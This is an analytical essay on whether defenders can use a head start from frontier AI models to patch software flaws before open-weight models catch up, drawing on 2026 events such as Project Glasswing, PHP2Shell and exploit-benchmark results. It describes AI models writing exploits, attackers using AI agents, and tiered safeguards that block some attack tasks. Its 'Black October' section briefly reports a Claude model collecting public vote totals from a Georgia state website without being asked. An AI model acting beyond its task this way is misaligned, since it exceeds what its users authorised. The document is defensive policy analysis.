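Recognition is the period between a frontier model first having an ability and people who can respond knowing about it. This step can take a while because developers don't always intend the abilities they produce. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described the hacking skill of the company's Mythos model as an unintended result of training it to write better code, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). A developer that tests its models well can complete this step before release.

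Finding a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could abuse, includes confirming that it is real. Fixing it means writing a patch, checking that the patch doesn't break anything else, and publishing it. Installation runs from publication until the machines in use have the patch. How many machines need it depends on the attack. Patching most computers may stop a program that spreads from one to the next, but a gang that wants to extort money from any hospital needs only one hospital without the patch.

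Attackers also need time to turn a newly available system into an attack. This may add little to the lag, since Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time needed to attack software flaws from months to hours.

### A browser and a hospital scanner

Suppose the lag is five months (150 days), which is within the range AISI measured for hacking. If defenders need 14 days to recognize the danger, 21 to find a flaw and 30 to fix it, they have 85 days left to install the fix. The times for the first three steps are invented.

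Moody's, the credit rating company, found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already exploit and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The 107-day figure fits a head start better, because nobody is attacking the new flaws yet. But both figures are for organizations in general, and some machines get patches much sooner than others. The table's assumed patch times are two weeks for a browser that updates itself and a year for a hospital scanner or factory controller updated only during annual maintenance.

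| System | Installation | All four steps | All four, if the first three go ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser (assumed) | 14 days | 79 days | 21 days |
| Typical organization (Moody's median) | 107 days | 172 days | 114 days |
| Scanner or controller (assumed) | 365 days | 430 days | 372 days |

With a lag of 150 days, the browser is ready more than two months early. The typical organization finishes three weeks late, and the scanner stays exposed for about nine months.

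The result for the typical organization depends on whose data we use. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports a median of only 43 days to fix a flaw, from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. At that speed, the typical organization would finish six weeks early. But the organizations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, so the median probably leaves out many flaws that stayed open.

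A median also gives little information about the slowest machines. If the same fraction of the remaining machines got the patch each day, a median of 107 days would mean about 15 months to reach 95% of all machines. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 companies, 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. This count exaggerates the delay because it excludes flaws that companies fixed quickly.

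Publishing a patch can also create an earlier deadline, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, and AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The timing figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't show that most patches lead to an attack within days. But in the example, an organization that waits 107 days to install a patch could be at risk from about day 70, before the trailing system arrives on day 150.

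### What extra capability speeds up

If a better model makes the first three steps ten times faster, the total time falls by 74% for the browser but only 14% for the scanner, because being better at finding flaws doesn't make a hospital take a scanner out of service any sooner.

The first three steps don't all speed up equally, either. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Poireault (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to Anthropic's strongest models, has found many flaws but produced few public fixes, partly because people have to check the findings. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same bottleneck in programs that accept reports from the public, where human reviewers can't keep up with AI-written submissions. ProPublica (2026)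 reports that Microsoft is also struggling to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Better AI may eventually do more of the checking and fixing.

Finding flaws faster could slow down patching. In 2026 Microsoft broke its own record for security updates three months in a row, according to Poireault. In 2025 the typical organization in Verizon's study had 16 flaws from the government's list to patch, up from 11 the year before, and the median patching time rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. One year's change doesn't prove that the extra flaws caused the delay, but people can install only a limited number of patches by hand.

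AI could help with installation, for example by testing whether a patch would disrupt a particular hospital's software. Owners can also protect some unpatched machines by disconnecting them from the internet. But someone with authority over a machine has to approve patching or disconnecting it, and having a thousand times more compute doesn't give a developer that authority.

An efficient general learning algorithm could leave defenders much less time. If its discoverer published it, a small group might have a human-level system about a month after the frontier developer did. In the example, only the browser would be ready by then, and only if the first three steps went ten times faster.

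### A backlog and a flow

The example follows a single flaw, but a large program has many, and programmers keep adding more.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and defenders find and remove a fifth of the remaining ones each month. If programmers add no new flaws, 328 are left after five months and 69 after a year. Defenders with a long enough head start can therefore clear nearly all of a finite backlog like this one.

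If programmers keep adding 50 flaws a month, the number of flaws falls until it levels off at about 250, when defenders are also removing 50 a month. Because new flaws keep appearing, defenders need a permanent lead to find them before attackers do. Checking code before release can greatly reduce the number of new flaws. If the checks stop 90% of them, the total levels off at about 25. Customers also don't have to install fixes for flaws caught before release, because they never receive those flaws.

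Better models can add to defenders' work even when nobody changes the code. A flaw too subtle for any current model becomes dangerous once a trailing system can find it, so each advance at the frontier may uncover another backlog of flaws to fix. If a better model arrives every few months and a hospital takes a year to install patches, the hospital will still be installing one set when the next arrives. A thorough search with today's best model also can't guarantee that a hospital scanner will stay safe over fifteen years of use.

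### Are flaws few or many?

The head start defenders need depends partly on the size of the backlog of flaws, which is hard to know. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. If he is right, fixing that flaw does little to hinder attackers, who will mostly find others. Garfinkel and Dafoe (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019) note that a 2017 study by the research organization RAND supports his claim, though not conclusively.

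The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose attackers and defenders each find 100 flaws at random. If both sides find only one flaw in common, each has found about 1% of the total, so there are about 10,000. If they find 50 in common, there are about 200, and the defenders have removed half of the flaws attackers could use.

AI may increase the overlap between the flaws that different searchers find, because similar models tend to find similar flaws. By November 2026, about 1,650 of the 7,349 findings on Glasswing's public list were duplicates, according to Poireault. But the searches used closely related models, so an attacker with a different model might find different flaws.

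Defenders also need to find only the flaws that attackers' systems can find. If Sanfilippo is right that a model's intelligence soon limits its search, a program might contain 10,000 flaws of which a trailing system could find only 200, however long it searched. A defender with a better model might be able to fix those 200 first, even if 10,000 were far too many to fix.

### When both sides search harder

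Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offense-defense balance usually changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. For example, an army can walk around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Earlier writers often described the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million offsets $2 million.

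They apply this to zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If each side searches at random, the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

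| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero days. After the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has few the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Rescorla's argument holds at the top of the table but not at the bottom.

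Finding the last few flaws helps the defender most. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs two units of effort to expect to find one zero day. If the defender finds 90, the attacker needs 10 units, and if it finds 99, the attacker needs 100. Roughly doubling the defender's effort, from the first case to the last, makes the attacker work 50 times harder.

AI that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as both sides searching harder, so in this model it helps attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect ambiguous, because attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would help defenders. Defenders win in the long run if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

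The basic model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the contest and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. To relax the second assumption, suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, but each patch reaches only half of the machines. The attacker can then use the 9 flaws it found that the defender missed and, on an average machine, about 40 more that the defender found but the owner hasn't patched. Slow installation can cancel most of the benefit of a nearly complete search.

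The model also assumes the defender is willing to pay for defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that the result matters only if companies invest in defense. A hospital that doesn't invest remains at an early stage, where more effort helps attackers, however much the frontier developer spends on its own software.

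The pattern also has exceptions. A ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles usually can't achieve complete cover, because too many interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average two of ten missiles get through ten interceptors, and 20 of 100 get through 100, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Pilz and colleagues add that the offense-defense balance may be especially decisive near a performance ceiling.

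### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can use a lead for more than patching. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier, which keeps getting more expensive, from controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. A task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to prevent access forever would have to watch more and more people, and would still fail. Toner therefore wants to use the delay to prepare.

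She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back new abilities for a limited time, which delays attackers' access to them. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices, so that preparation starts sooner. With a good forecast, defenders can complete the recognition step before the ability exists.

Many of the preparations she lists don't require AI. Governments can train the people who run critical infrastructure, plan how the economy would recover from a major attack, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Such measures can limit the damage from flaws nobody has found. A hospital that can restore its records quickly is less vulnerable to extortion, whichever flaw let the attacker in.

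*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI abilities developed for defense can also speed up attacks, and may shift the balance between attack and defense in unpredictable ways. For example, a flaw-finding tool that is simple and cheap enough for every hospital would be just as accessible to people who attack hospitals.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no lag at all. She is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years. A general system that many people could train would be close to that case, because it might create threats in several fields at once, each requiring its own preparations.

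### Eighteen hard months

In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to match Mythos within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models to do so a year to 18 months after that, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). His forecast for the Chinese models already looks too slow, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index in August.

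Clinton gave a shorter estimate in a talk on June 24. Converge Digest reports that he expected advanced hacking abilities to reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months, but it also gives 7 to 10 months as the current lag. Open-weight models would gain these abilities between January and April 2027 if the period is counted from the talk, or between November 2026 and February 2027 if it is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

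In remarks the same month, Clinton reportedly expected about 18 very hard months. The remarks may come from his June 9 appearance in Rubrik's *One Frontier* (2026), a conference session on AI and recovery from cyberattacks, but the wording is uncertain without a transcript.

He expects the hard period, from when attackers get the new abilities until defenders catch up, to last 18 months. Defenders need that time plus the 7 to 10 months before it begins, a total of 25 to 28 months from June 2026, so they would be ready between July and October 2028. On these figures, the lead covers about a third of the time they need.

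This roughly matches the early end of another of Clinton's forecasts. In the abstract of his talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), he wrote that software will stop shipping with security bugs in two to five years, because every developer will check their code with a model as capable as Mythos. He calls this "the permanent defender advantage". If it takes the full five years, the hard period would last more than four years instead of 18 months.

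Clinton works for a company that sells such models, and his forecast is mainly about new software. Better code written in 2028 won't make a factory controller from 2015 safer unless somebody updates or replaces the controller. Checking software with a Mythos-class model may also not be enough once attackers have a better model.

He also warns that the advantage depends on keeping the model's parameters secret and "inverts overnight" if they leak. An efficient general algorithm could have much the same effect without a leak, because attackers could train a comparable system themselves. Defenders would still benefit from any patches they had already installed.

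## What did defenders achieve with a head start in 2026?

The closest thing so far to a real test of the defensive edge began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at writing exploits than earlier ones. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave access to about 50 organizations that build or run important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that was almost as good at hacking.

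### The length of the head start

Z.ai announced the Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, which was 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It released the weights about two weeks later. Defenders who had Mythos Preview from the first day therefore had a head start of about 143 days.

Anthropic itself had a longer head start. Its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says it had been scanning open-source software with the model for a few months, so it had probably begun before the announcement. About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) dates this expansion to early June, which gave the newcomers about 12 weeks. A hospital outside the program had no head start of its own, but it could install any patches the partners published.

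OpenAI ran a similar program, Daybreak, and expanded it in June, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Patch the Planet, its effort for open-source software, tries to spare volunteer maintainers extra work by having security engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it and then help write the patch. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned its whole research staff to the first phase.

The 143 days are a lead over attackers who had to wait for GLM-5.3 because they needed a model that nobody else controlled. Other attackers may have been able to use GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April and which scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index. But OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account.

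### What the partners found

Anthropic wrote that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later and much larger total from Anthropic of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, plus 5,500 from its scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic based the total on a survey of only some partners and thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check most of this because companies don't need to publish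 flaws they fix in their own internal systems.

Published flaws give a more independent measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Software companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so many of the additional flaws probably have patches.

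Microsoft's monthly updates show the same trend. Bicer (*Patch Tuesday March 2026*, 2026) counted 78 fixes in March, compared with an average of 93 over the preceding year. Ullrich (*Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, 2026) counted 622 in July, not including the 427 fixes to browser code that Microsoft takes from Google's Chromium project.

Epoch AI also collected the partners' assessments of the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attacks on a company's own systems) in under three weeks. Palo Alto and Cloudflare both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

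The model did much worse on curl, a small data-transfer program that many security experts had already examined. It reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only one, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than the AI tools he had used before.

### A better model or a bigger budget?

Epoch AI points out that the surge in April and May could have come from higher spending. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and Daybreak added to the total. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 spent, a company that raises its monthly spending from $1 million to $3.6 million will find 3.6 times as many flaws with no improvement in the model.

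To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to search the same code with both models on the same budget. Mozilla's two searches come closest to that test, but they covered different versions of Firefox, and Anthropic's update gives no budget for either. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Sanfilippo's experience with OpenBSD suggests that recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

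The curl result is also ambiguous. Earlier AI scanners may have been nearly as good as Mythos Preview, or so many people may have already checked curl that few flaws were left for any model to find.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that earlier models were already good at it. It sees a clearer advance in writing exploits, where the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Writing exploits also saves defenders from checking false alarms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier says Mythos is not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

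If spending explains most of the surge, Glasswing mainly contributed money and attention, and defenders could have begun the same work earlier with older models. Attackers with enough money could also have found many of the same flaws without waiting for GLM-5.3. A lead in model quality would then have mattered less than how much each side spent.

### From finding to fixing

The best record of how many flaws people fixed covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Claude models list possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them. Anthropic or the firms then report flaws to the software's maintainers, who decide whether and how to fix them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. The mailing-list host Openwall (2026) and Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, recorded earlier versions of the dashboard.

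| Date | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,560 | 421 | 16% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The middle row is close to the date when GLM-5.3's weights came out. By then, maintainers had patched 1.6% of the candidates. The outside firms had found that about nine in ten of the candidates they checked were real, so more than 20,000 real flaws were probably still unpatched. Many of these were minor, though, and maintainers may have fixed some without telling Anthropic.

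In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder of a flaw makes it public, and most reports were recent. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also wrote that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

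Many findings were also less serious than the model had estimated. Outside firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a larger difference. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the two highest severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

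VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most critical account. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, just 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows 208 more patches over roughly the same period. Neither source explains the mismatch, but the ledger looks incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic. Even the 629 patches on the dashboard are a small fraction of the flaws reported.

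The same article reports that in October Anthropic launched a service that sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. Of 34 published reports about curl, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. This accuracy is far below the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only findings that outside firms have checked. VulnCheck argues that the new service shifts the checking to maintainers.

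Companies patched vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects did, which Anthropic attributes mainly to companies fixing their own software while open-source projects rely on volunteers. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By late November Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Nobody has published how many of the partners' 129,000 vulnerabilities have been fixed.

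Even less is known about how widely the fixes have been installed. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that this does not mean the fix is in wide use.

### Black October

So many serious flaws and attacks became public in October 2026 that some security experts called the month "Black October". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, attribute many of the events partly to AI, which discovered some of the flaws and helped attackers exploit others. But Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, notes that human error caused some of the incidents.

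The most alarming disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. An OpenAI model found two flaws in it that were about ten years old (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. The defenders soon lost this lead. Details leaked before the planned announcement, and PHP released its fixes on October 21, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. The first attempts to exploit the flaws came four days before the fixes, on October 17, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Large-scale attempts began shortly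 after the patches came out. Jacobson (2026), in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*, describes governments and organizations around the world scrambling to install the patches and an urgent warning from the US National Security Agency.

Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the flaws as actively exploited on October 26 and gave civilian agencies three days to act. But *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) found that CISA uses this label even when attackers have only tried to exploit a flaw. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced a successful attack, then withdrew the claim. In Palo Alto's case, someone had broken into a European government agency that ran vulnerable PHP software, but the company could not confirm that the intruder got in through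 these flaws.

The first confirmed successful attack hit decoy servers that the AI company Perplexity ran to attract attackers (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). The company's researcher reported it on October 24, three days after the patches were released. By October 27 there was no sign of mass exploitation (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). Organizations that patched within two days therefore did so before the first confirmed attack. Others could not patch so quickly. Cisco and Oracle were still working out which of their own products contained the flaws, and many web servers run outdated versions of PHP.

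An AI model found the PHP flaws, but it's not clear that AI helped anyone attack them. Attackers' use of AI is better documented in other cases. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organizations, using AI to break into internet-facing systems and steal data while a person approved the AI's actions. Lake also reports that a hacker used ARTEX, an AI agent for penetration testing, in a major case that began in late September.

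Other incidents from that month had little to do with attackers catching up. In one, a Claude model working on a statistics project collected public vote totals from a Georgia state website without being asked. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautions that the industry has a long history of large thefts.

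Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners published. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws it traced, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in a file-sharing program from Rejetto. Owners may have patched the others in time, or most may not have been worth attacking.

### Would April have been worse?

One can read the events after August as a success for the head start, because a model close to Mythos Preview became public and no catastrophe followed. Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, at first drew a different conclusion. A few weeks before the PHP disclosure, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. At that point GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. If he was right, the threat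 was smaller than Anthropic feared, and defenders needed the head start less than they thought.

GLM-5.3 arrived after nearly five months of repairs. In April, Firefox still had most of the 271 flaws Mozilla later fixed, and Windows lacked the hundreds of patches released that summer. We therefore can't infer from the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release what attackers would have done with the same model in April.

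The repairs can't fully explain why there were so few attacks. Maintainers of open-source software had patched only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had found, yet few attacks followed there either. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview, and a flaw is only one part of an attack. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox exploit that works only if the attacker also gets the victim to visit a particular website. Attackers may also need more than a month or two to build a new model into their operations. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed so far, since victims often discover a break-in long after it happens.

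Lambert was less confident by October 30. He still mostly stood by his view, but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a difficult period. He now expects the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, which seems a fairer description of October than either a catastrophe or a false alarm.

### Would more time have helped?

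The head start seems to have been too short, judging by the open-source record. When the weights of GLM-5.3, the trailing system, came out around August 28, maintainers were still within the usual 90-day deadline for flaws that Anthropic had reported since the end of May.

PHP2Shell supports the same reading. The flaws had existed for about ten years in software that much of the web depends on, and they were still unfixed 54 days after GLM-5.3 became available, despite a five-month search with the best models. That search was therefore far from complete, though nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws.

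A few more months at the same pace would have accomplished little, though. Between early September and November 2, maintainers patched about 208 more flaws while Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 flaws already reported but not yet fixed, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. The work would probably take less time than that, because some fixes go uncounted and some reports are duplicates or wrong. Still, the number of people available to check and fix flaws limited progress more than the amount of time did.

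According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. The change would make sense if attackers find the same flaws sooner, but it would also give volunteers a third of the time for work they were already struggling to do.

### Who had the tools

The third explanation is that the head start reached too few defenders. About 200 organizations had joined Glasswing by June, including many of the richest technology companies. An adviser at the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that very large organizations patched PHP immediately because they had the staff, while small and medium-sized businesses would suffer most. OpenAI has written that security teams for critical infrastructure have long lacked resources, and has called for giving more defenders AI that is good at security work. Its president,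 Greg Brockman, argues in *The Defender's Window* that organizations need to improve their security at unprecedented speed.

Wider access doesn't have to help attackers as much as defenders. In October Anthropic opened its models to more security professionals in three tiers. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards in the most restricted tier, meant for purely defensive work, blocked 46. The next tier, which allows authorized attacks on a customer's systems, blocked none. A company could offer the first tier widely and check applicants for the second more carefully. It could have done some of this sooner if the safeguards had been ready, but in May Anthropic thought nobody's were strong enough for a general release.

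But access alone would not have solved the open-source problem, because the maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and another model that finds flaws would have added to them. OpenAI pays engineers to check findings and help write patches, which addresses the shortage of labor more directly, but we can't tell how well this works without a comparable public count of its results.

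The evidence fits this explanation better than the other two, if "reach" includes people as well as software. Partners that owned their code and had paid staff fixed a great deal in five months, while volunteers working on shared software fixed little. Small organizations depended on both groups for patches, which they then had to install themselves.

### A follower with its own data centers

The case is a weaker guide to what would happen if general AI became cheap to train. Z.ai is a large company that announced GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, so defenders knew when their head start would end. A small group with an efficient learning algorithm might build its own system within weeks of the leader without telling anyone.

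The leader also had little opportunity to benefit from its surplus compute. Anthropic had enough to find tens of thousands of flaws, and a thousand times more compute would mostly have added to a list that people couldn't work through. Better AI could take over some of that work, but the companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that the patches AI writes today can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them.

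## Is a system one generation behind still dangerous?

Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it ranked behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits. So better models already existed than the one attackers would soon download. How much that helps defenders depends on whether attackers need the best model or just a good enough one.

### Good enough to beat the target

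A model used for hacking has to get past the defenses of a particular target, such as a hospital's network. A more capable model elsewhere doesn't protect the hospital unless somebody uses it to improve those defenses. Byrnes makes the same point about pandemics. On this view, any system capable enough to get past a target's defenses is dangerous to that target, even if more capable systems exist.

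In Johnson (2026), *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says the important change in cheaper models is that they have become useful enough to be worth their price, not that they are catching up with the frontier. By his account, an open model would have gotten lost in a long, complex task half a year earlier, but by August it could often finish one. Because it was cheap, users could also run it for longer than an expensive model and sometimes get better results. XBOW sells automated security tests, so it benefits when customers worry about such models.

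Attackers may even prefer a trailing open-weight model. Saxe points out that a frontier developer logs what its customers do, so an attacker who uses its service risks exposing their tools and targets. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips leaves no such record. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that a developer can repair a closed model when people find a way around its safeguards, but nobody can recall open weights.

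### When the threshold moves

The counterargument is that an attacker who keeps the same model faces harder targets every month, because defenders use better models to find flaws, check new code and watch their networks.

Suppose a model can break into 40 of 100 targets on the day it becomes public, and defenders secure a fifth of the still-vulnerable targets each month. The table shows how many it can still break into in later months, and how that number changes if 10 of the 40 never receive updates.

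| Months after release | All 40 receive updates | 10 of the 40 never do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 | 0 | 10 |

The old model loses most of its value in both cases, but in the second it stays dangerous to ten targets indefinitely. An industry expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open models to do the most damage to devices like these, including old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which owners rarely patch and sometimes don't know they have.

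A leader's rank matters if defenders keep using its models. Suppose a target repaired with the best current model can withstand every weaker one, and trailing systems are five months behind. A target repaired within the past five months is then safe from those systems. One last repaired a year ago is exposed to any capabilities frontier models gained in the seven months after the repair.

The two arguments imply different results for a single model over time. If thresholds stay where they are, GLM-5.3 should work about as well against its targets in 2028 as it did in 2026. If defenses improve, it should fail against more targets each month, and attackers should keep moving to newer models. The most direct test would be to run one model against successive versions of the same software.

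### How close was GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview?

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and evidence that a freely available model is dangerous supports Anthropic's decision to restrict its own. The team's main test, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and a program scores the results.

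ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google has fixed all 41. For each flaw, the model gets the patch and a version of V8 without it. At the highest level, the exploit can run any code the attacker chooses inside V8, which is roughly like taking over one browser tab.

GLM-5.3 reached that level in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Anthropic's results. A difference of six successes could easily be chance. In a second test, on other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of runs and Mythos Preview in 6%.

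These counts are hard to compare with other published figures. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 21 of the 41 flaws, or 51%, but it counted a flaw if any attempt on it succeeded. The newer figures, including the 14%, count every attempt. If the 410 attempts were ten on each flaw, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws that it exploited every time. The number of different flaws matters because a model that can exploit more of them gives an attacker more targets. Z.ai's own score of 54.4% on ExploitBench probably includes credit for partial progress.

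The comparison with earlier models supports the threshold argument. GLM-5.2 scored near zero on ExploitBench and failed all 100 tasks in Anthropic's second test. GLM-5.3, released two months later, could do something dangerous that GLM-5.2 could not, even though the US government's CAISI put both models about four months behind the frontier.

Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 a popular browser and asked it to look for weaknesses. Within a day the model had found several previously unknown flaws and used them to build a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer but did not publicly name the browser.

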